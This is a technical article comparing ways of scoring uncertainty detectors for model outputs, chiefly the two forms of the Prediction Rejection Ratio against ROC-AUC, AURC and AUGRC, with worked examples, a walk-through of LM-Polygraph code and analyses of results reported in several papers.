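
Scoring the words the model wrote worked better on every set, and the advantage was larger for translation. Malinin and Gales explain that a sentence usually has many acceptable translations. Entropy is high when the model could have chosen other good words, even if the ones it chose are fine.

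The perfect detector's curve also differed between the tasks because the errors were distributed differently. It was barely better than random for translation but far better for the recordings of read books. Between 55% and 75% of the book transcripts had a word error rate of at most 10%, and a few had much higher rates, so replacing those few removes most of the total error. BLEU scores were spread over the whole scale, and very few translations reached 100, so no small group of sentences accounted for most of the loss.

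A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose five translations have errors of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and five transcripts have errors of 0, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.9. Replacing the worst translation lowers the average error from 0.70 to 0.52, while replacing one at random would lower it to 0.56 on average. Replacing the worst transcript lowers the average error from 0.20 to 0.02, while replacing one at random would lower it to 0.16 on average. Over the full range, a perfect detector's area is 11% smaller than the random area for the translations and 76% smaller for the transcripts.

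PRR divides the gain from rejection by the largest possible gain, so it doesn't show how large that possible gain is. A PRR of 45.8% on translation is almost half of a small possible improvement, while 65.9% on clean recordings is about two thirds of a large one. Anyone deciding whether rejection is worthwhile needs the curves as well as the ratio.

PRR is probably lower for translation because BLEU is an unreliable measure of quality, which is also the explanation Malinin and Gales give. A model can be rightly confident in a good translation that shares few words with the reference, and PRR then penalizes the detector because BLEU scored the translation too low. Malinin and Gales suggest comparing uncertainty with human judgements instead, which would cost more. Another possible explanation is that there is less to gain from rejecting translations, but the results for the meeting recordings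 make this less likely. Few of their transcripts were correct and their errors were spread out, so their perfect curve looked more like the ones for translation. Yet their best PRR, 66.8%, was about as high as for the clean recordings.

### Scoring only the answers kept

Retained-answer PRR is for systems that decline to answer. Nobody replaces the rejected answers, and the curve shows the average quality of those that remain. Vashurin and colleagues define it as

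PRR = (detector area − random area) / (perfect area − random area).

The order of subtraction is reversed because the curve now shows quality, so a larger area is better. For right-or-wrong labels, quality is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so average quality is accuracy.

| Answers kept | Accuracy, detector | Accuracy, random (expected) | Accuracy, perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
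| 5 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.600 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.600 | 1 |
| Average | 0.803 | 0.600 | 0.870 |

Retained-answer PRR is therefore 0.203/0.270, or 0.753, while replacement PRR for the same five answers is 0.667. The two differ because rejecting an answer makes the set smaller only in the retained-answer form. Replacing the right answer with a score of 0.7 left the error rate at 20%, but removing it without a replacement lowers accuracy from 75% to 67%, because the remaining error is then one of three answers instead of one of four.

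A value of 1 still means a perfect ranking and 0 still means no improvement over random, but the lowest possible value is no longer −1. If a detector rejected all three right answers before the two wrong ones, its retained-answer PRR would be −1.16.

Negative values also occur with real models. Vashurin and colleagues grouped the outputs of two language models by length and scored each output's quality with AlignScore, a program that checks whether one text supports another. P(True), which uses a model's own assessment of whether its answer is true, had a PRR of −0.51 on outputs of 7 to 24 characters. They suspect that the models were too small to detect gaps in their own knowledge.

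In the same comparison, the PRR of a score based on the probability of the whole output fell from 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters to 0.26 for outputs of more than 210. The PRR of a score based on agreement between samples was almost the same for the shortest outputs (0.64) and the longest (0.63), and varied between 0.56 and 0.78 for the lengths in between. Longer outputs also came from different tasks, so length may not be the whole reason for the drop. The comparison was possible because a graded quality score applies to both one-word answers and paragraphs.

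Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?*, used retained-answer PRR to test uncertainty scores for programs that turn a sentence into a graph of its meaning. For 1,898 sentences, they measured quality by how similar the program's graph was to one made by people, and uncertainty by how much the program's best few candidate graphs disagreed. With one of these disagreement scores, average PRR fell from 0.345 for three candidates to 0.141 for ten. For the least accurate program, the average PRR over all the disagreement scores fell below zero with ten candidates, so rejecting its most uncertain graphs would have left worse graphs on average than rejecting at random.

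### The calculation in LM-Polygraph

LM-Polygraph is an open-source library of uncertainty scores and tools for evaluating them. Its code for the area under the retained-answer curve, *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.pred_rej_area*, is short enough to follow step by step with the five answers.

| Step | Variable or function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale the quality scores | `normalize` | 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 |
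| Count the answers | `num_obs` | 5 |
| Multiply by the highest rejection rate and round down | `num_rej` | 5 |
| Put the quality scores in order, least uncertain answer first | `sorted_metrics` | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Add them up one by one and keep the last `num_rej` totals | `cumsum` | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 |
| Divide each total by the number of answers in it, then reverse the list | `scores` | 0.600, 0.750, 0.667, 1, 1 |
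| Average the list | `prr_score` | 0.803 |

The list runs from no answers rejected to all but one rejected, so the code never averages an empty set. Kumar and colleagues write the area as an integral over rejection rates and round the number of rejected answers down, which gives the same result.

The code labels its result "prr", but 0.803 is only the detector's area. To get PRR, we still have to subtract the random area, which is the average quality of all the answers (0.600), and divide by the perfect detector's gain. Running the same code with the negative of each quality score as the uncertainty gives the perfect area, 0.870. The code also contains the comment "smaller scores is better", although a larger area is better.

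The rescaling in the first step does not change PRR if it only shifts and stretches the scores. It does change the raw area, which is another reason not to compare raw areas between datasets.

### Stopping at 50%

In the code, `max_rejection` sets the highest rejection rate, and its default of 1.0 covers the full range. Setting it to 0.5 gives PRR@50, which uses only the half of the curve where the system keeps most of its answers. With 1,000 answers, PRR@50 averages 500 points, from no answers rejected to 499 rejected.

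*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) uses PRR@50 as its main measure because rejecting more than half of the answers is "typically impractical". It cites Vashurin and colleagues for this choice, but their formula doesn't specify a range of rejection rates. Two papers can therefore use the same formula and name for numbers that aren't comparable.

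The argument from practicality is reasonable for a chatbot or a translation service, which would be of little use if it declined most requests. It's weaker for a system that automates only the easy cases. In the grading study by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, a school that tolerated errors in 10% of automatic grades would have had to reject 69% of the grades even with the better of two uncertainty scores, and PRR@50 leaves out that part of the curve.

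Another argument for a cut-off is that the right-hand end of the retained-answer curve depends on very few answers. With 1,000 answers, the curve's height at a rejection rate of 99% is the average of only ten. This supports stopping somewhere before 100%, but not at 50% in particular.

With the 50% cut-off, PRR ignores the order of answers within the more certain half, because the system keeps all of them. The five answers are an extreme case, since the code rounds 2.5 down to 2 and averages only the points with five and four answers kept. The score then depends only on whether the most uncertain answer is wrong. It is, so the detector's area is 0.675, the same as a perfect detector's, and PRR@50 is 1.

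PRR@50 works with graded quality scores, as the full-range version does. On Llama-3.1 8B, Vazhentsev and colleagues' new detector had a PRR@50 of 0.549 on multiple-choice questions scored by accuracy and 0.509 on German–English translations scored by COMET. The detector achieved about half of the possible gain on both tasks, but the size of that possible gain may differ greatly between them.

### Other names for the same area

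For right-or-wrong labels, the area under the retained-answer curve has older names. The area under the curve of the retained answers' accuracy against rejection rate is the AUARC, which is 0.803 for the five answers. The area under the curve of their error rate against coverage is the AURC. Error rate is one minus accuracy and coverage is one minus rejection rate, so AURC = 1 − AUARC = 0.197.

Neither area shows by itself how good a detector is. With random rejection, the AURC equals the model's error rate, so an accurate model can have a low AURC with a useless detector. Normalised AURC corrects for this by placing the detector between perfect and random:

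normalised AURC = (AURC − perfect AURC) / (random AURC − perfect AURC)

For the five answers, this is (0.197 − 0.130) / (0.400 − 0.130), or 0.247. The value is 0 for a perfect detector and 1 for a random one. Full-range retained-answer PRR is one minus this number, 0.753, so the two always rank detectors in the same order. The conversion works for PRR@50 only if the AURC stops at the same rejection rate.

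The identity for replacement PRR can help show which form of PRR a paper reports. Piatrashyn and colleagues recorded 2,411 steps that Qwen3-80B took in the household simulation, and another model, GPT-5.2, judged 856 of them wrong. They computed three uncertainty scores from token probabilities, once for the action Qwen3-80B chose and once for the reasoning it wrote beforehand. If they had used full-range replacement PRR, each score's PRR would match 2A − 1.

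| Uncertainty score | ROC-AUC | 2A − 1 | Reported PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action, mean token entropy | 0.710 | 0.420 | 0.424 |
| Action, perplexity | 0.684 | 0.368 | 0.399 |
| Action, sequence probability | 0.704 | 0.408 | 0.417 |
| Reasoning, mean token entropy | 0.596 | 0.192 | 0.168 |
| Reasoning, perplexity | 0.616 | 0.232 | 0.193 |
| Reasoning, sequence probability | 0.682 | 0.364 | 0.279 |

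The reported values differ from 2A − 1 by as much as 0.085, which is far too much for rounding to explain. Ties probably don't explain it either, because long passages of reasoning seldom have exactly the same probability. The reported values are therefore almost certainly some version of retained-answer PRR.

PRR is higher than 2A − 1 for all three action scores and lower for all three reasoning scores, so no simple rescaling would turn one column into the other. On the same steps and labels, the perplexity of the action and the sequence probability of the reasoning have nearly the same ROC-AUC (0.684 and 0.682), but their PRRs are 0.399 and 0.279.

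## Why can the two numbers rank detectors differently?

ROC-AUC and retained-answer PRR can rank detectors differently even on the same answers, because they give different weight to badly ranked errors. Every out-of-order pair lowers ROC-AUC by the same amount. An error among the most confident answers lowers full-range retained-answer PRR far more than an error elsewhere. An error lowers PRR@50 by the same amount wherever it ranks within the more confident half.

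On right-or-wrong labels, replacement PRR equals 2A − 1, where A is the ROC-AUC, so it always ranks detectors in the same order as ROC-AUC. In the rest of this section, "PRR" means the retained-answer form.

### Ten answers and two detectors

Suppose three of a model's ten answers are wrong, and two detectors rank the ten from most confident (1) to least confident (10). Detector X puts the errors at ranks 1, 9 and 10, and detector Y puts them at ranks 5, 6 and 8.

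There are 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. X's error at rank 1 has no right answers ahead of it, while its errors at ranks 9 and 10 each have all seven ahead of them. That makes 14 correctly ordered pairs, so X's ROC-AUC is 14/21, or 0.667. Y's errors have 4, 4 and 5 right answers ahead of them, which makes 13 correctly ordered pairs and a ROC-AUC of 0.619.

For PRR, we need the accuracy of the answers that remain as we reject from the least confident end.

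| Answers kept | Accuracy, X | Accuracy, Y | Accuracy, perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 9 | 0.778 | 0.667 | 0.778 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| 7 | 0.857 | 0.714 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.833 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average, all rows | 0.676 | 0.817 | 0.935 |
| Average, 6 to 10 kept | 0.809 | 0.675 | 0.871 |

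Random rejection leaves accuracy at 0.700 on average. Full-range PRR is therefore (0.676 − 0.700) / (0.935 − 0.700) = −0.10 for X and (0.817 − 0.700) / (0.935 − 0.700) = 0.50 for Y. PRR@50, which uses only the sets of 6 to 10 answers, is (0.809 − 0.700) / (0.871 − 0.700) = 0.64 for X and (0.675 − 0.700) / (0.871 − 0.700) = −0.15 for Y.

| Measure | X | Y | Better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.667 | 0.619 | X, narrowly |
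| Full-range PRR | −0.10 | 0.50 | Y |
| PRR@50 | 0.64 | −0.15 | X |

Full-range PRR and PRR@50 use the same formula but give different results for which detector is better than random. X is good at finding the first few answers to reject. After two rejections, only one of its remaining eight answers is wrong, compared with three of eight for Y. Y is good at finding a few answers to trust, since its four most confident answers are all right. X's most confident answer is wrong, so a threshold can exclude it only by rejecting every answer.

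X is better when we reject between one and four answers, the two tie at five, and Y is better beyond that. ROC-AUC and PRR can rank two detectors differently only if their curves cross like this. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, at equal accuracy, one detector's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere if and only if it is better at every coverage. This is because, when both detectors score the same answers, the one that keeps fewer errors among the same number of answers has caught more errors and rejected fewer right answers. A detector that is better at every coverage therefore can't score lower on either ROC-AUC or PRR.

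### What one error costs at each rank

We can find the effect of a single error by adding up how much it contributes to the error rate of each set of kept answers that contains it. An error at rank i is in every set of i or more answers.

In retained-answer PRR, one error among k kept answers adds 1/k. Over the full range, an error at rank i among n answers therefore costs

1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n.

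In ROC-AUC, each error adds 1/n to every set that contains it. This follows from the identity between ROC-AUC and replacement PRR, which scores the whole list every time. An error at rank i therefore adds (n − i + 1)/n in total, an amount that falls linearly as i increases. PRR@50 sums only over sets larger than half the list.

| Rank of the error | ROC-AUC | Full-range PRR | PRR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
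| 1 | 1.0 | 2.929 | 0.646 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.929 | 0.646 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.429 | 0.646 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.096 | 0.646 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.846 | 0.646 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.646 | 0.646 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.479 | 0.479 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.211 | 0.211 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

(In PRR@50, rank 6 costs as much as rank 1 because the smallest set has six answers.)

Adding up the penalties for each detector's three errors ranks X and Y the same way as before. In ROC-AUC, the total is 1.3 for X and 1.4 for Y, so X does better. In full-range PRR, the totals are 3.24 for X and 1.83 for Y, so Y does better. X's error at rank 1 alone adds a larger penalty than all three of Y's errors combined. PRR@50 penalizes that error no more than an error at rank 6, so the totals are 0.96 for X and 1.63 for Y, and X does better.

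Because the number of errors is fixed, only differences in penalty between ranks affect how detectors compare. In full-range PRR, swapping an error at rank i + 1 with the right answer just ahead of it adds 1/i to the error's penalty. The increase is 1 at the top of the list and 1/9 at the bottom. In ROC-AUC, the same swap adds 1/10 at either end. In PRR@50, it adds nothing within the top six ranks and between 1/9 and 1/6 below them.

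Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) derive the same sum for AURC in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. They show that for a very long list, an error's weight in the sum approaches −ln q, where q is the share of answers that are at least as confident as the error. They describe AURC as a redistribution of the error rate because these weights average 1 over the whole list. In the table below, we also scaled the weights for ROC-AUC and PRR@50 to average 1.

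| Position of the error | ROC-AUC | Full-range PRR | PRR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 2.00 | 6.91 | 1.39 |
| Top 1% | 1.98 | 4.61 | 1.39 |
| Top 10% | 1.80 | 2.30 | 1.39 |
| Middle | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| 75% down | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 90% down | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

The penalty for a single error in full-range PRR can grow without limit as the list of answers gets longer, while in ROC-AUC it is never more than twice the average penalty.

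### What the cut-off changes

Piatrashyn and colleagues stop at a rejection rate of 50% because "excessive rejection artificially inflates quality measures". Including the smaller sets left by higher rejection rates does raise Y's PRR from −0.15 to 0.50, but it lowers X's from 0.64 to −0.10. The perfect detector's curve covers the same range, so PRR's denominator already includes that detector's gain from heavy rejection.

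The cut-off helps to explain why, in the same study, the perplexity of the action and the sequence probability of the reasoning had nearly equal ROC-AUCs but very different PRRs. Equal ROC-AUCs mean the errors have the same average rank under both scores. The action score probably resembles detector X, with more errors among the most uncertain answers and more deep among the confident ones. PRR@50 doesn't penalize errors further for being that deep. If so, the gap would be narrower with full-range PRR and might reverse.

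### Traub and colleagues' objection

Traub and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't average the error rate of kept answers over thresholds. They say the average puts too much weight on confident errors. They accept this error rate at a single threshold. For example, a patient whose scan has passed a system's check might want to know how often results that pass are wrong. But that rate covers only answers the system has kept. Someone comparing detectors in general wants to know how likely any answer is to be both wrong and kept, including answers the system would reject at some thresholds.

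Three rankings of 20 predictions illustrate this. The second has the same accuracy and ROC-AUC as the first but a better AURC. The third has lower accuracy and a lower ROC-AUC than the first, but its AURC is still better. The first ranking has the worst AURC because it contains one very confident error.

Their replacement is the area under the generalized risk coverage curve (AUGRC). At each coverage, it counts the undetected errors as a share of all answers instead of a share of the kept ones. With e as the error rate and A as the ROC-AUC,

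AUGRC = e(1 − e)(1 − A) + e²/2.

AUGRC is the chance that a random answer is wrong and gets past a threshold set at the score of another random answer, so lower is better. For the ten answers, AUGRC is 0.07 + 0.045 = 0.115 for X and 0.08 + 0.045 = 0.125 for Y. In each sum, the first term is the amount added by imperfect ranking, and the second is what would remain with a perfect detector.

When the answers are fixed, e is constant and AUGRC depends only on A, so it always ranks detectors in the same order as ROC-AUC. It equals the area under the curve that Malinin and Gales used for replacement PRR, and Traub and colleagues note that the two curves correspond. AUGRC therefore adds information to ROC-AUC only when the detectors score different answers, because it then also reflects accuracy.

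"Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems" compares AUGRC with AURC on six image datasets, using 13 confidence scores. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the three best scores on five of the six datasets. To check that this wasn't an accident of the test images, the researchers redrew each test set 500 times and averaged the ranks. The rankings by each measure were stable.

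This is good evidence that the weight on confident errors can change a ranking, but it doesn't quite compare PRR with ROC-AUC. Some of the scores require a differently trained classifier, so the detectors had different errors to find. Part of the change in ranking also comes from tuning, because Traub and colleagues selected training settings separately for each measure in the main comparison. On the BREEDS dataset, the DG-PE score ranked seventh by AURC and second by AUGRC. When they used the AUGRC-selected settings for both measures, it ranked joint first by AURC and second by AUGRC.

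AUGRC and AURC rank two scores in opposite orders on the CIFAR-10 dataset. DG-Res is a confidence score from a classifier trained with the option to abstain. MCD-PE measures how uncertain a classifier is over repeated runs with random parts of it switched off. The classifier with DG-Res was more accurate, and DG-Res ranked its errors better. AUGRC accordingly put DG-Res third and MCD-PE seventh, but AURC put them eighth and fifth. Tuning can't explain this reversal, because the ranks are the same under both ways of choosing the settings.

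DG-Res had the worse AURC because of a few of its 446 errors. Its four most confident errors produced four peaks in the error rate of the kept answers, all at coverages below about 27%. For both scores, the images with the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so the errors that worsened AURC the most may not have been real errors.

### The case for penalizing confident errors heavily

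Confident errors are the hardest to stop with a threshold. Someone who raises the threshold until only 50 of 1,000 answers remain presumably does so because errors would be serious. One error among those 50 is an error rate of 2%, and that is the rate people relying on the answers will experience. AUGRC counts it as 0.1%, because it divides by all 1,000 answers. ROC-AUC has the same weakness, since an error at the top lowers it by less than twice as much as an error in the middle. By this argument, full-range PRR correctly ranks Y higher, because Y's most confident answers can be trusted.

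*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* defends AURC for a related reason. Each rejected answer goes to a larger model or a human expert, so coverage determines the cost of running the system. A curve of errors against coverage shows how errors change with that cost, while a ROC curve doesn't show coverage directly.

The weighting can also be useful in training. Zhou and colleagues use AURC as a loss function, so that training reduces confident errors first. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) compares the resulting weights with those of inverse focal loss, which gives more weight to examples on which the model is confident.

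These arguments support a penalty for confident errors, but not one as steep as full-range PRR's. With 1,000 answers, an error at rank 1 carries a penalty of 7.49. Sets of ten answers or fewer contribute 2.93 of that, or 39%, and sets of 100 or fewer contribute 69%. Hardly anyone would build a system that answers only 1% of its questions, so much of the penalty comes from situations that are unlikely to occur.

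PRR@50 ignores too much of the ranking for a system that keeps only the most confident 30% of its answers. It gives the same score whether a detector places its confident errors in the top 10% of answers by confidence or between 40% and 50%, although the system would reject all of those errors in the second case.

### Function calls

In one clear example, ROC-AUC and PRR rank detectors differently for models that act by calling functions, such as a function that transfers money. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) tested uncertainty scores on eight open models. A program judged each call by comparing its structure with that of a reference call.

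The simplest strong detector was the negative log-likelihood of the whole call, which adds up the surprise at each token. Many of these tokens are punctuation that the format requires, such as brackets and quotation marks, so Ye and colleagues tried adding up the surprise only at tokens that affect the meaning, such as the function's name, the values passed to it and the tokens that determine how many calls there are. Both versions scored the same calls, so only the ranking changed.

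The table shows how much the restricted score improved on the full one. PRR@30 stops at a rejection rate of 30%. The full-range column comes from normalised AURC, which is one minus full-range PRR.

| Test set | ROC-AUC (median change) | PRR@30 | PRR@50 | Full-range PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | −0.012 | +0.04 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Multiple | −0.004 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Parallel | 0.000 | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
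| Parallel-Multiple | +0.017 | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| Simple + Multiple | −0.005 | +0.02 | +0.03 | −0.01 |
| Simple + Parallel | −0.012 | +0.03 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Multiple + Parallel-Multiple | +0.009 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| All four combined | 0.000 | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Simple + Irrelevance | +0.007 | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| All four + Irrelevance | +0.005 | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.03 |

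(In "Multiple", the model must choose among several functions. In "Parallel", it must make several calls. In "Irrelevance", none of the functions fits the request.)

PRR rose on all ten sets at both cut-offs. The changes in ROC-AUC were small, went in both directions and were never statistically significant. Ye and colleagues explain that the restriction improves the order among the most uncertain calls, which determines PRR@30 and PRR@50, while ROC-AUC also depends on the rest of the ranking.

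This explanation is correct but incomplete. An out-of-order pair at the uncertain end lowers ROC-AUC as much as one anywhere else, so an improvement there should raise ROC-AUC too. If ROC-AUC stays the same or falls, the order has probably become worse among the more confident calls. The full-range column supports this: on Simple + Multiple, PRR@50 rose by 0.03 while full-range PRR fell by 0.01. Full-range PRR adds only the sets that keep half the calls or fewer, so errors in those sets must have become more common, at least on average. The restricted score seems to be better for rejecting a few calls and no better, or slightly worse, for picking out a few to trust.

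The evidence for the improvement is also weaker than ten wins out of ten would normally be. Six of the sets combine the same few task sets, so they aren't independent, and Ye and colleagues don't calculate a p-value from the wins for this reason. The average gain is 0.04, while the typical standard error of PRR@50 for a single model ranges from about 0.04 to 0.14.

In the same experiment, ROC-AUC and PRR ranked two scores in opposite orders. Ye and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to function calls by sampling ten calls and grouping those with the same program structure. The unrestricted likelihood score was better than this version of semantic entropy on all ten sets by median difference in ROC-AUC, but semantic entropy was better by PRR@30 on all eight sets that could be solved with the available functions.

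| Measure, all four task sets combined | Likelihood of the whole call | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| PRR@30 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| PRR@50 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Full-range PRR | 0.63 | 0.48 |

Semantic entropy wins with a cut-off at 30%, roughly ties at 50% and loses clearly over the full range. This is probably because the entropy is zero whenever all ten samples agree, so it cannot rank the most confident calls against each other. This doesn't affect PRR@30 if the unanimous calls are all among the 70% that the system always keeps, but it lowers full-range PRR substantially.

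### How often the measures agree

The measures often agree on the best detector. In *LProp*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on a model's internal states and compared it with seven other scores on fixed sets of 1,024 answers. In all three combinations of model and dataset, their detector had the best ROC-AUC, the best AUARC and the highest accuracy after rejecting 30% of the answers. On fixed answers, AUARC ranks detectors in the same order as full-range PRR. A detector that is better than its rivals at nearly every threshold will rank first on all of these measures.

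A fair comparison of the two measures requires the same answers and the same labels. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) reports both ROC-AUC and full-range PRR for 46 detectors. On one of its four datasets, which asks for long answers, PRR uses a graded quality score, while ROC-AUC counts any answer below 0.5 on that score as an error. If the two measures rank detectors differently on that dataset, the cause could be the 0.5 cut-off rather than how each measure weights confident errors.

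*Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (Chung, Song et al., 2026) reports ROC-AUC and PRR for five uncertainty scores. The tests used two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on five datasets, with ten solved examples in each prompt. Two of the scores are based on function vectors, which summarize the task using the model's internal activations. Another, UQ_ICL, is an earlier method for splitting uncertainty into parts.

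ROC-AUC and the Prediction Rejection Ratio ranked different uncertainty scores first in four of the ten combinations of model and dataset.

| Model and dataset | Best by ROC-AUC | Best by PRR |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, Emotion | UQ_ICL (0.681) | Function vector (0.374) |
| 13B, WordNet multiple choice | UQ_ICL (0.912) | Function vector (0.875) |
| 13B, GSM8K | Self-function vector (0.638) | UQ_ICL (0.337) |
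| 13B, Emotion | UQ_ICL (0.680) | Function vector (0.410) |

Chung and colleagues call the PRR results "consistent" with those for ROC-AUC. That is fair for the two scores based on function vectors, taken together, because one of them was best in six combinations by ROC-AUC and in eight by PRR. It isn't true of UQ_ICL, which had the highest ROC-AUC of the five scores on Emotion with the larger model but the lowest PRR, 0.036.

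Comparing every pair of scores, not only the winners, shows that most of the disagreement between ROC-AUC and PRR comes from UQ_ICL. Five scores make ten pairs in each combination, or 100 in total. The two measures agree on which score is better in 77 pairs and disagree in 22, with one tie. UQ_ICL is in 18 of the 22 disagreements. Among the other four scores, the measures agree on 56 of 60 pairs.

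Some of these disagreements may have causes other than the weights. On the AG News dataset with the smaller model, semantic entropy had a ROC-AUC of 0.532 and a PRR of 0.548. If the PRR covers the full range, no single ranking can produce both numbers. ROC-AUC fixes the average rank of the errors, and full-range PRR is then highest when the errors are all next to each other, because the penalty for an error falls more and more slowly down the ranking. With 30% of answers wrong and a ROC-AUC of 0.532, the highest possible full-range PRR is about 0.40, and no other error rate raises the limit to 0.548. Chung and colleagues may have stopped PRR at a lower rejection rate, broken ties in a favourable order, or used slightly different scores for the two tables. Any of these could also have changed which detector came out ahead in some comparisons.

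## How does the error rate affect the two numbers?

ROC-AUC and replacement PRR don't change with the error rate if every answer is either right or wrong and the distributions of the detector's scores for right answers and for wrong answers stay the same. Retained-answer PRR does change under these conditions. For example, when the share of wrong answers rises from 10% to 80%, the full-range PRR of a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.70 can fall from 0.43 to 0.28, while its PRR@50 rises from 0.39 to 0.62.

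This contradicts the common claim that PRR does not depend on the error rate. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) calls PRR "independent of classification performance" and concludes that it can be used to compare models with different error rates. Malinin and Gales repeat the sentence. Both papers contrast PRR with the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on the error rate.

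Both of those papers used replacement PRR, but later papers make the same claim about the retained-answer form. Bakman and colleagues say that normalisation makes PRR "resilient to label imbalances", which is why they chose it as their main measure. In *PropUQ-MAS*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested uncertainty scores for groups of language models working together on a task. They divided by the perfect detector's gain to make PRR "independent of the base accuracy".

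### One detector at several error rates

Suppose a detector flags 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. It ranks every flagged answer as more uncertain than every unflagged one, and the order within each group is random.

The detector flags a random wrong answer but not a random right one with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. It flags both or neither with probability 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44, and in those cases the two answers are in the correct order half the time. The ROC-AUC is therefore 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70, whatever the error rate.

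Replacement PRR equals 2A − 1 on right-or-wrong labels, so it is 0.40 at every error rate.

For retained-answer PRR, we need the share of all answers that the detector flags, s, and the share of flagged answers that are wrong, w. With an error rate of e,

s = 0.6e + 0.2(1 − e) and w = 0.6e/s.

If we reject a share r of all answers, and all of them are flagged, we remove (w − e)r more errors than random rejection would. Dividing by the share of answers kept, 1 − r, gives the gain in accuracy, (w − e)r/(1 − r), until we have rejected all the flagged answers. The gain then stays at (w − e)s/(1 − s), because the remaining answers are in random order. Averaging over all rejection rates gives (w − e) ln(1/(1 − s)). A perfect detector flags exactly the wrong answers, so it has s = e and w = 1, and

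full-range PRR = (w − e) ln(1/(1 − s)) / [(1 − e) ln(1/(1 − e))].

The logarithms cancel only if the detector flags exactly as many answers as there are errors. For this detector, that happens at an error rate of one third, where the PRR is 0.40. The PRR is above 0.40 at lower error rates and below it at higher ones.

For PRR@50, we stop at r = 0.5. The detector's area is then

- (w − e)[ln(1/(1 − s)) − s + (0.5 − s)s/(1 − s)] if s is at most 0.5
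- (w − e)(ln 2 − 0.5) if s is larger.

The same formulas give the perfect detector's area, with s = e and w = 1.

| Error rate | ROC-AUC | Replacement PRR | Full-range PRR | PRR@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| 99% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.66 |

Agnimo and colleagues use the full range of rejection rates, and Vazhentsev and colleagues stop at 50%. This detector separates right answers from wrong ones equally well on easier and harder questions, but the full-range measure would make it look worse on the harder ones, and PRR@50 would make it look better.

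### Why the two forms move in opposite directions

Full-range PRR is a weighted average of PRR@50 and the same ratio for rejection rates above 50%. Each weight is the share of the perfect detector's total gain that comes from that half of the range.

| Error rate | Perfect detector's gain from the first half | Ratio in the first half (PRR@50) | Ratio in the second half | Full-range PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
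| 10% | 47% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 28% | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 12% | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

If 80% of 1,000 answers are wrong, even a perfect detector can't remove all the errors by rejecting half the answers. At best, every answer it rejects is wrong. Our detector comes fairly close, since 92.3% of the answers it rejects are wrong, compared with 80% for random rejection. It achieves (92.3 − 80)/(100 − 80) = 0.62 of the possible gain over random rejection.

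In the second half of the range, the perfect detector eventually keeps only the 200 right answers. Our detector leaves 480 answers unflagged, of which only 160 are right, so the accuracy of the answers it keeps never rises above 33%. Full-range PRR is low because most of the possible gain is in this half.

At an error rate of 10%, a perfect detector removes all 100 errors with its first 100 rejections. Our detector rejects 240 answers to remove 60 errors. This leaves 5.3% of the remaining answers wrong, which is 47% of the possible reduction in error rate. The slow start lowers PRR@50, but full-range PRR also includes the second half of the rejections, where the detector stays at 47%.

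A change in the error rate can reverse a ranking by PRR@50. Suppose a more cautious detector flags 35% of the wrong answers and no right ones. Its ROC-AUC is 0.675 at every error rate, which is always lower than the original detector's. By PRR@50, it is worse at an error rate of 10% (0.35 against 0.39) but better at 80% (0.69 against 0.62). A benchmark that uses PRR@50 could therefore favour cautious detectors just because its questions are hard.

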